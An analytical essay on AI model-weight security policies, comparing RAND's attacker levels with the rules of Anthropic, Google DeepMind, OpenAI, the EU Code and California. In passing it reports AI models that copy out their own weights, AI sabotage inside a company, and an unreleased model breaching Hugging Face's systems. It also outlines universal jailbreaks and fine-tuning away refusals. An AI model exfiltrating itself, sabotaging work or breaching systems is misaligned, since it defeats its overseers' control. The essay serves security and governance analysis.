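# Why weight-security rules triggered by biological and chemical weapons risk are built to stop non-state rather than state attackers

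## Model weights, theft and levels of attacker

Weight security means protecting an AI model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the largest models have terabytes of them. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model. Several AI developers have published policies that commit them to stronger weight security once a model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developers also specify which attackers the security should stop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has the clearest rule. It aims to protect its weights from criminals, terrorists and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), but not from state operations that single out the company.

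### What a thief gets

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations on text, and the weights are the numbers those operations use. A developer finds them by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is good. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at under half a US cent for about 750 words by RAND's estimate. A thief also has to know the model's architecture, meaning how the operations fit together. But the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many more employees know it than have access to the weights, an engineer can memorise it, and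 a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

A thief therefore avoids the cost of training. The thief also avoids most of the developer's safeguards against misuse, because nearly all of them run on the developer's own machines. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Software and staff also monitor the traffic for signs of misuse, and the developer can close a suspect customer's account. None of these safeguards apply to someone who runs stolen weights on private or rented computers.

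Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is stored in the weights, so a stolen copy will refuse them too. But the thief can remove the refusals by training the copy a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the first model the company released under stricter rules, treats this as likely to be easy.

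Stealing a model makes more sense for a would-be weapon maker who needs prolonged help than for one who needs a single answer. The biosecurity specialists whom Anthropic consulted said that making such weapons takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to have one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come over a long period and many exchanges. Anthropic does not try to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It worries about users who come back for months, and a stolen copy would let them do so without being monitored.

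A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### Stealing the weights and jailbreaking the service

An attacker can also get around a model's safeguards without stealing its weights. A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a publicly available model to ignore its safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on some questions and fail on others. Somebody with a months-long project would need a universal jailbreak, which works reliably across a whole subject, and Anthropic concentrates its defences on jailbreaks of this kind.

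A jailbreaker still has to use the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can notice the jailbreak, close the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic pays outsiders who find and report universal jailbreaks, has contractors watch public forums and black markets for others, and aims to reinforce its filters within days or weeks of a discovery. Its testers found that universal jailbreaks took experts significant effort to discover, and that some made the model noticeably less capable. Stealing the weights gives an attacker the whole model permanently, whereas a jailbreak tends to give access that is temporary and sometimes degraded.

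In the jailbreaker's favour, the attempt costs almost nothing and anyone with an account can make it. Stealing weights means getting into a company that is trying to keep people out. This is why Anthropic pairs two sets of requirements at each safety level, a deployment standard for the public service and a security standard for the weights. Neither is worth much alone. If a terrorist group can get months of dangerous help through an ordinary account, it has no reason to steal anything, and excellent filters are no obstacle to a group that already has the weights. (A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, as RAND notes, there is no longer any value in guarding particular copies.)

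### Naming the attacker first

Nobody can secure a computer system against every attacker, least of all one that has to answer the public's questions all day. Security engineers therefore start by deciding which attackers to keep out, and then work out how much to spend and which defences to build.

To build its scale of security levels, RAND first sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, which it calls operational capacity and numbers OC1 to OC5. It then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from password cracking to an armed break-in, and estimated with experts how likely an operation in each category was to succeed at each. Each defence goes into the lowest security level whose matching attacker has a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it guards against, which in practice means better than about one in five. For example, the experts thought planting a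 spy among job applicants was a poor prospect for criminal gangs but feasible for state agencies, so the defences against it begin at the fourth level.

This gives five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker category with the same number. The table shows RAND's figures for the approximate upper limit of an operation in each category.

| Attacker category | Level meant to stop it | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Example actors |
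|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | SL1 | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | SL2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups; well-resourced terrorist organisations; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
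| ***Non-state protection ends above this row; state-level protection begins below it*** | | | | | |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | SL4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | SL5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

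An OC4 operation differs from a criminal gang mainly in having a state behind it, and budget is a poor guide to that difference. Budgets grow tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold at each of the steps before and after. State backing gives an OC4 operation legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and staff who can recruit informants or enter buildings. The operation also uses tools the state has already paid for, so another attack costs the state far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. RAND identifies a group of attack methods that are probably out of reach for OC3 attackers but within reach for OC4 attackers, though it counts eight of them in one chapter and about a dozen in its introduction.

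RAND thinks the leading cyber nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 attacks a year, so a company cannot expect to avoid them by being unimportant. OC5 attacks are the exception, and RAND is more cautious about the matching defence, SL5. It says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

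The line between non-state and state attackers is also less clear than it appears in the table. The categories apply to operations, and one organisation can run operations in several categories. A skilled hacker group is running an OC3 operation when it spends months on a single company, but an OC2 operation when it attacks targets at random. Likewise, bulk phishing by a state agency is not an OC4 operation, and a developer does not need SL4 to stop it. RAND gives example actors only as an aid to intuition. An operation's resources determine its category, so an operation by a private group with a state's resources would be classed with those of states.

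The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the research know-how behind AI models, reprints both sets of definitions and builds on them. The report explains that the scale is for working out what protection a developer would need to stop a particular attacker, and it leaves the developer to decide whether to try to stop that attacker. A company might reasonably hold its weights to the fourth level and its know-how to the second if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

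### Uplift, thresholds and insiders

For weapons risk, that judgement depends on uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with the other tools they could use. If a biology student with textbooks and a search engine gets stuck partway through a weapons project and the model helps them past the obstacle, that progress is the uplift. A scientist who solved the same problem long ago, during years in a government weapons programme, gains nothing from the same answer. Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the model, and the same weights can be dangerous with one user and nearly useless to another.

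A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The stronger safeguards can apply even when it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covered models that could give people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached this threshold. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had. The company adopted the stronger protections as a precaution and reserved the right to drop them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

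An insider is someone whose job already gives access to the organisation, such as an engineer who works with the weights every day and could copy them without hacking anything. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, although a single employee has far less money, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The two defences only partly overlap. Anthropic divides insiders into two kinds. A "basic" insider, such as a recruiter, has no access to the systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which is similar but not identical to RAND's SL3, covers only the basic kind. RAND's own example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who would probably count as sophisticated under Anthropic's definition.

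### The puzzle

The weapons that trigger these rules can kill on a very large scale, and Anthropic itself calls them the most dangerous categories of weapons. Even so, Anthropic describes ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which puts it at about the third of RAND's five levels. It excludes the state operations that would have the best chance of stealing the weights. Anthropic's reason is that it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm these state attackers can already do.

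## What Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers and leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that ties the safeguards on a model to what the model can do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, was in force when Anthropic first put a model under ASL-3. It commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To clarify "most attackers", it lists which groups are in scope and which are not.

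### The two lists

| Group | In scope? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | None |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | Yes | None |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes | None |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | None |
| Anthropic's own employees | Partly | Only those without access to the systems that process weights, and not those a state has compromised |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes | The methods must not include novel attack chains |
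| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | Anthropic's examples are novel attack chains and compromised insiders |
| Non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | About ten groups, all able to devise novel attack chains that use zero-days |

An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold, such as one employee's laptop, to the thing they want to steal. A novel chain is one the attacker has newly devised. It often relies on zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

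The standard therefore covers some state hacking. A government agency might send the same phishing email to thousands of companies, or scan the internet for outdated servers, and Anthropic has to withstand such attacks. This probably takes little extra work, because criminals use the same methods and Anthropic has to stop them anyway.

Some attacks seem to fit both lists. Suppose an intelligence service targets Anthropic with carefully written emails to a few engineers, but uses only well-known malware. The attack is on the excluded list because it is targeted. But it involves no insider or novel chain, and Anthropic describes the state methods it covers as "not novel attack chains". The attack is probably out of scope, since Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it and mentions novel chains only as an example. However, corporate spies also choose their targets, and defences that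 work against them should also stop much of the state espionage that relies on known methods.

In its May 2025 account of putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic excluded "nation-state attackers" in general, along with "APT-level actors". APT (advanced persistent threat) is the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded intruders who can stay inside a network for months. The policy itself is worded more precisely, although Anthropic doesn't name the ten or so non-state groups it has in mind.

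To claim that it meets the standard, Anthropic must map the threats to its weights, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits that include attacks by outside experts, and document how the protections carry over to other companies' machines that run its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether Anthropic has shown that it meets the standard. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy. If Anthropic can't show that it meets the standard, it must find interim measures that give the same assurance, and it has committed to deleting the weights if it can't do that either.

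Anthropic therefore judges its own compliance, so the wording of the lists matters. When it moves a group to the excluded list, it no longer has to make the case that its security protects against that group.

### The trigger: CBRN-3

ASL-3 applies once a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold, where it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once Anthropic can no longer show that the model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic defines the threshold by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes these attackers have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start.

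The year and the funding make the test stricter. A student with only a weekend and no money would fail at almost any weapons project, with or without AI, so a test that assumed those limits would make every model look safe.

The 2023 baseline has a similar effect. If Anthropic compared each new model with whatever was then online, including rival chatbots, a dangerous model could seem to add little risk just because other dangerous models already existed. Anthropic says it wants to know how much risk the current generations of models are creating, and concedes that comparing models with the 2023 baseline is hard in practice.

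"Full access" means access without safeguards. Anthropic tells its testers to assume that jailbreaks and weight theft are possible, and so to test versions of the model with the refusal training removed. It also tells them to allow for improvements a realistic attacker could make, such as further training or expert prompting. The threshold is therefore based roughly on what the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

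Anthropic defines CBRN-3 in two slightly different ways. The summary table covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the detailed appendix covers help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that was very good at helping people make an agent but no use for spreading it would meet the appendix definition, though arguably not the summary one. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and it plans to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

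The people in this definition have no state weapons programme behind them. Anthropic has a separate threshold, CBRN-4, for models that would substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and it expected that threshold to require the next standard up, ASL-4. Anthropic also requires ASL-3 security at one threshold unrelated to weapons, AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

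### The wording before May 2025

Anthropic published version 1.0 of the policy in September 2023. It describes the policy's principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft. Early editions also defined each level partly by a specific list of required controls, an approach Anthropic later called overly rigid.

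With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic moved from prescribing particular controls towards stating the result the controls should achieve. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic also "clarified which actors are in and out of scope" for ASL-3 security. It loosened the lower standard, ASL-2, by dropping a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Its reason was that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful abilities.

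On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3, which is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Some are counter-espionage measures, such as sweeping its offices for listening devices and planting fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic also planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to the real weights. Staff would instead have to request temporary access each time.

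Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from 31 March 2025, added the CBRN-4 threshold. Its two lists of attackers are identical to those in version 2.2, which followed six weeks later and changed the scope only in a footnote about employees.

### What Anthropic put in place for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). The activation was precautionary and applied to Claude Opus 4, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic's previous model had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided to have the protections ready before it needed them. It expected to revise them with experience.

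Anthropic's security team considered six kinds of attack:

- compromising employees' devices
- tampering with software or suppliers that the company relies on
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- breaking into its cloud systems
- using limited access to gain wider access
- getting the data out

Anthropic reports adding more than 100 controls against these attacks to those already in place under ASL-2, and describes four in some detail.

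Anthropic regards limits on outgoing data, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, as the most unusual of the four. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so an intruder who reaches them still has to copy out an enormous file without anybody noticing. At 10 megabytes a second, two terabytes would take more than two days. Capping the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights makes a theft slower and easier to spot, so security staff can cut it off. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary. It expects eventually to set them so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult even for somebody who had thoroughly compromised its systems. It might later have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

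Two-party control requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. An attacker who takes over a single account therefore shouldn't be able to reach the weights with it.

The other two controls concern software. Employees' computers run only programs that Anthropic has approved in advance, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Engineers must cryptographically sign their changes to sensitive code, and some changes need additional reviews. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

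Anthropic had estimated that ASL-3 would take 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. At activation it reported 5.2 per cent, a figure that includes staff in "security-adjacent" roles as well as the security team.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't judge how well the controls work from their number. Outside auditors examined the initial design and suggested important improvements, and Anthropic hires professional testers to attack its systems. It also admitted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Among other things, it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

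Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first published assessment of the catastrophic risks from all its models together, lists further controls in place by February 2026. People with privileged access to the company's cloud systems have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also blocks sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which should make a stolen password or login token useless on the thief's own computer. At that time, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were all under ASL-3, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 remained under ASL-2.

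These controls work the same way whoever the attacker is. A cap on outgoing data, for example, slows down a foreign intelligence service as well as a criminal gang. The scope clause governs what Anthropic has to show, so a state attacker may still find the weights hard to steal, even though Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against one.

### The insider amendment

Anthropic changed the footnote on employees in version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the activation. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

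Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" based on their access to the systems that process the weights, not their skill. An engineer who can request an hour on those systems therefore counts as sophisticated even if unskilled, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic.

| Insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant with no access to weights, acting for money | In scope | In scope |
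| The same accountant, working for a foreign state | In scope, unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| Engineer who can request access to weights, acting for money or out of anger | In scope | Out of scope |
| Highly skilled engineer with access, working for a foreign state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The third row matters most because the employees who work with the weights are the best placed to steal them. After the amendment, Anthropic no longer had to show that it was highly protected against any of these employees, even when no state was involved. Anthropic calls this change "a minor revision" on its policy updates page.

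Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that the employees who might be capable of stealing the weights are too few to affect the risk significantly. For AI R&D-4, the concern is mostly that an AI system might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

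The argument that theft matters little because jailbreaks are the likelier route applies equally to theft by criminals, which Anthropic still undertakes to stop. So the case for treating insiders differently has to rest on how few of them there are. A company with a few dozen people near the weights has fewer potential thieves than one with thousands, but one thief is enough, because a stolen copy is permanent and can be passed on. The number of employees with access matters only through the chance that at least one of them will steal the weights, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that chance in the changelog.

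The amendment looked worse because Anthropic made it eight days before the announcement. To release Claude Opus 4 under version 2.1, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was highly protected against engineers with access to the weights, a requirement the amendment removed. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic worked through its threat models, as the policy required before activating ASL-3, and concluded that insiders mattered less than it had assumed. Anthropic may also have found that it couldn't meet the older wording and changed it instead. The changelog doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Anthropic argues there only from the threat models and doesn't state whether it could have met the earlier requirement.

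Insiders still faced many obstacles after the amendment. Two-party control is aimed at the people the footnote excludes, and an engineer acting alone can't simply copy the weights and leave. Anthropic also promised to keep strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

The exclusion is harder to apply to people who don't work for Anthropic. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the model runs on computers operated by companies that also develop their own AI models. The standard is meant to stop corporate espionage teams, and the corporate rivals best placed to take the weights are those that already host them.

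Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems and doesn't mention who employs them. If a cloud provider's engineers count as insiders, the footnote excludes the corporate spies best placed to steal the weights. If they don't count, Anthropic has to show that it is highly protected against people who control the hardware its model runs on, which would be very difficult.

Anthropic says the standard also applies to the companies that host its models. Its policy requires it to document how the models meet the criteria in those companies' environments, and its account of activating the standard lists what the companies must have: protections against their own insiders, logs of who did what, approval requirements for access, logically separate systems, and code review by more than one person.

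This should make it hard for a single dishonest employee at a cloud provider to steal the weights. It would do much less against theft ordered by the provider's management, because the same company would approve the requests and keep the logs. Such theft seems unlikely, since the provider would risk a lot of business and its reputation. But then the provider's incentives would be keeping the weights safe, and the standard is supposed to be about Anthropic's protections.

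### Version 3 and "opportunistic theft"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations on its own, because it argues that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on.

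The trigger changed too. CBRN-3 gave way to a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic also labels CB-1. It still concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. (Novel weapons have their own threshold, CB-2.)

Anthropic kept its list of excluded attackers in the rewrite. Its February 2026 report again leaves out state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level means, and insiders with access to the weights. The exclusions now apply to misuse of the public service as well as to theft, whereas in version 2.2 they applied only to the security standard.

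Anthropic recommends that every leading developer "make a strong argument" that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with known biological or chemical weapons. On security, Anthropic thinks this will probably require "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central controls on outside applications and software updates.

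This suggestion is well short of ASL-3, and its wording is closer to ASL-2, under which Anthropic aims for security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND's scale puts opportunistic professionals in the second category of attacker, below the criminal syndicates and terrorist organisations in the third. A gang that spends months targeting a single AI company isn't opportunistic, so a developer could take the suggested precautions and still have little protection against several of the groups that Anthropic names in its standard.

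The recommendation requires more than its example. A developer who read it strictly would have to consider every way stolen weights could reach a small team, including theft by a capable gang that then sold them. The developer might well need something like ASL-3 to make a strong argument on that point. But Anthropic leaves developers to make the argument themselves, and one who wanted to spend less could point to the single security precaution the recommendation mentions.

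Anthropic's plans for itself are stricter than its recommendation for the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, the company undertakes to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known weapons. The policy's industry-wide recommendation is worded as it was in the February version. Anthropic issued three smaller revisions between those two versions, mostly about other matters. Version 3.3, in May 2026, came closest to this subject by revising the threshold for novel weapons.

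Anthropic believes it already meets its own recommendation. In February 2026, it wrote that it was highly uncertain whether its ASL-3 models had reached the threshold for known weapons, but that its safeguards were sufficient if they had. It described theft of the weights as "very challenging for the majority of attackers". By July, it expected to keep meeting the recommendation but would not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

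## Comparable security tiers at other developers and in law

Anthropic's closest rivals don't promise to keep state attackers out once a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and neither the European Union nor California explicitly requires them to. Some of the rules name the attackers that security should stop, while others call for security without naming any.

Safety policies like Anthropic's have become common among developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, the research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, counted twelve developers that had published one.

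### A lower level for weapons than for AI research

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) closely matches Anthropic's policy. A model reaches its capability threshold for CBRN weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. For such models, Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+", a level it added to RAND's scale, which combines RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". These measures might include a team dedicated to insider risk, identity checks on staff with sensitive access, and professional testers who imitate the most skilled intruders.

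In setting this level, Google DeepMind considered that some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so a theft of the weights could do a lot of damage. But it also considered that the people who would gain most from the model are probably less capable of stealing it than RAND's OC3 groups, such as criminal syndicates.

Anthropic leaves out state attackers because it expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do. Google DeepMind instead asks whether the people the model would help could steal its weights. If that argument works, a developer who relied on it alone would also have no reason to guard against a major criminal gang, and could stop at SL2.

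The "+" in Google DeepMind's SL2+ is meant for well-resourced non-state attackers. The published reason for the level fits plain SL2 better, probably because the "+" is new and the reason may predate it. Google DeepMind's changelog for April 2026 lists the "+" as an enhanced level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, also describes it as a higher bar than before. Google DeepMind may also have considered a capable gang that steals the weights and passes them on, but it doesn't mention this.

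On paper, Google DeepMind's level 2+ is weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3 because it leaves measures against "unilateral access" and data exfiltration (copying the weights out) to the next level, SL3. Anthropic already uses both at ASL-3, through two-party control and limits on outgoing data. The actual gap may be smaller or may not exist, because Google DeepMind describes only what each level "may include" and adds that its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

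The same Google DeepMind framework recommends state-level protection for AI research capabilities rather than weapons capabilities. Google DeepMind sets SL3 for a model that has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It sets SL4, the lowest level meant to stop a typical state operation, for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. It reasons that anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly build much more powerful ones.

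That choice fits the idea that security should depend on who would benefit from stealing the weights. A terrorist cell with a few rented computers couldn't do much with an automated AI laboratory, but a large state could, and large states are also the most capable of stealing the weights.

The idea that security should depend on who would benefit from stealing a model doesn't fit cyberattacks so well. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with hacking, yet it recommends only level 2+ rather than security meant to stop states. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation.

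Google DeepMind also cites the burden on innovation when it explains its security levels for manipulation and for both kinds of AI research, but not for CBRN weapons. Its specific case for stopping at level 2+ on weapons therefore depends on who would steal the weights rather than on that burden, although it says elsewhere in the framework that all its safeguards should balance safety with innovation.

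All of these levels are conditional commitments. Google DeepMind presents them as the minimum the whole industry should adopt, and thinks they will do little good if only some developers follow them. It also allows itself a lower level in some cases, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify its security by pointing to the others.

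### Europe's minimum attacker

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's Safety and Security chapter to comply with the AI Act. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website reproduces the chapter.

Signatories must write down a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their security should stop. The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats", insiders and "other expected threat actors". The word "including" introduces this list, and the glossary defines it as marking the minimum a signatory must do.

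The Code also defines non-state external threats as attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the target. These are RAND's figures for OC3, with euros in place of dollars. A signatory therefore has to aim for about the third of RAND's five levels, whether or not it accepts the argument that people trying to make weapons are bad at stealing model weights. Google DeepMind's level 2+ would satisfy this part of the Code only if the extra measures stopped such a group.

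The Code applies the same minimum, with no specific biological or chemical trigger, to all four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Signatories can phase in their security as a model becomes more capable, but the Code doesn't set one level for models that help with weapons and another for models that help with AI research. Its minimum is therefore about the same as Anthropic's but doesn't depend on Anthropic's reason.

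State attackers could still count as "other expected threat actors", but the wording leaves the developer to decide whether they do and to defend its conclusion. Given how many operations RAND thinks the leading states can run, a large AI developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect to be a target. But the security commitment is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, so a developer could use Anthropic's argument that states would gain too little from the weights to raise the CBRN risk much. It would then have to make a similar case for cyberattacks and the other risks, where a state might gain a lot more.

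The Code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's standard. Its definition of insider threats covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights. Anthropic's standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, and senior researchers would often count as sophisticated. A signatory that submitted Anthropic's two lists as its Security Goal would probably not meet the Code's requirement on insiders.

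The Code also lists measures for unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores a copy, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Signatories report all this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, together with the Security Goal and an explanation of how the measures meet it.

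The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. A developer might therefore have told only the AI Office which attackers its security is meant to stop.

The Code has one large exemption for developers, who don't have to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense if a thief would download the better model instead. It also means that a single open release can remove the security requirement from every weaker model, including models that could help with weapons.

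### Rules that name no outside attacker

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

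According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, a High rating in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, and external deployment also requires safeguards against misuse. The responses to a Critical rating were "not yet specified". At that point, OpenAI therefore had a higher threshold for danger but no higher level of weight security to go with it, although one might expect a Critical rating to require stronger protection against thieves.

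OpenAI describes its security in more detail in a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework divides CBRN risk into three tiers. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. It is in Tier 3 if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Tiers 2 and 3 are close to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

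OpenAI doesn't attach a level of weight security to any of the tiers. It describes one set of controls for its frontier models, including encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and limits on outgoing data. It names insiders as a threat and says it screens and monitors its staff. But it doesn't say which outside attackers it expects to withstand, by type or by RAND level.

The missing list of attackers makes OpenAI harder to hold accountable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's security is weaker than Anthropic's, and several of the controls are the same. An auditor can pass or fail Anthropic on whether it is highly protected against organised criminals. With OpenAI's public document, the auditor can check that the controls exist but has no stated attacker to test them against. OpenAI uses the document as its public summary under the EU Code, so its report to the AI Office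 should contain a Security Goal that lists the attackers.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework. The rewrite came amid concerns about hacking rather than weapons. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, stressed the need for better monitoring, alignment and containment of the company's models during training. Containment is mainly meant to stop a model from escaping and doing harm. Some of the same barriers might slow a thief, but OpenAI didn't present the work as a reassessment of who might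 steal the weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, likewise names no level of attacker. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises this requirement as protection from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase includes everyone from a careless employee to a foreign intelligence service, and it doesn't specify how much protection a developer must provide against any of them.

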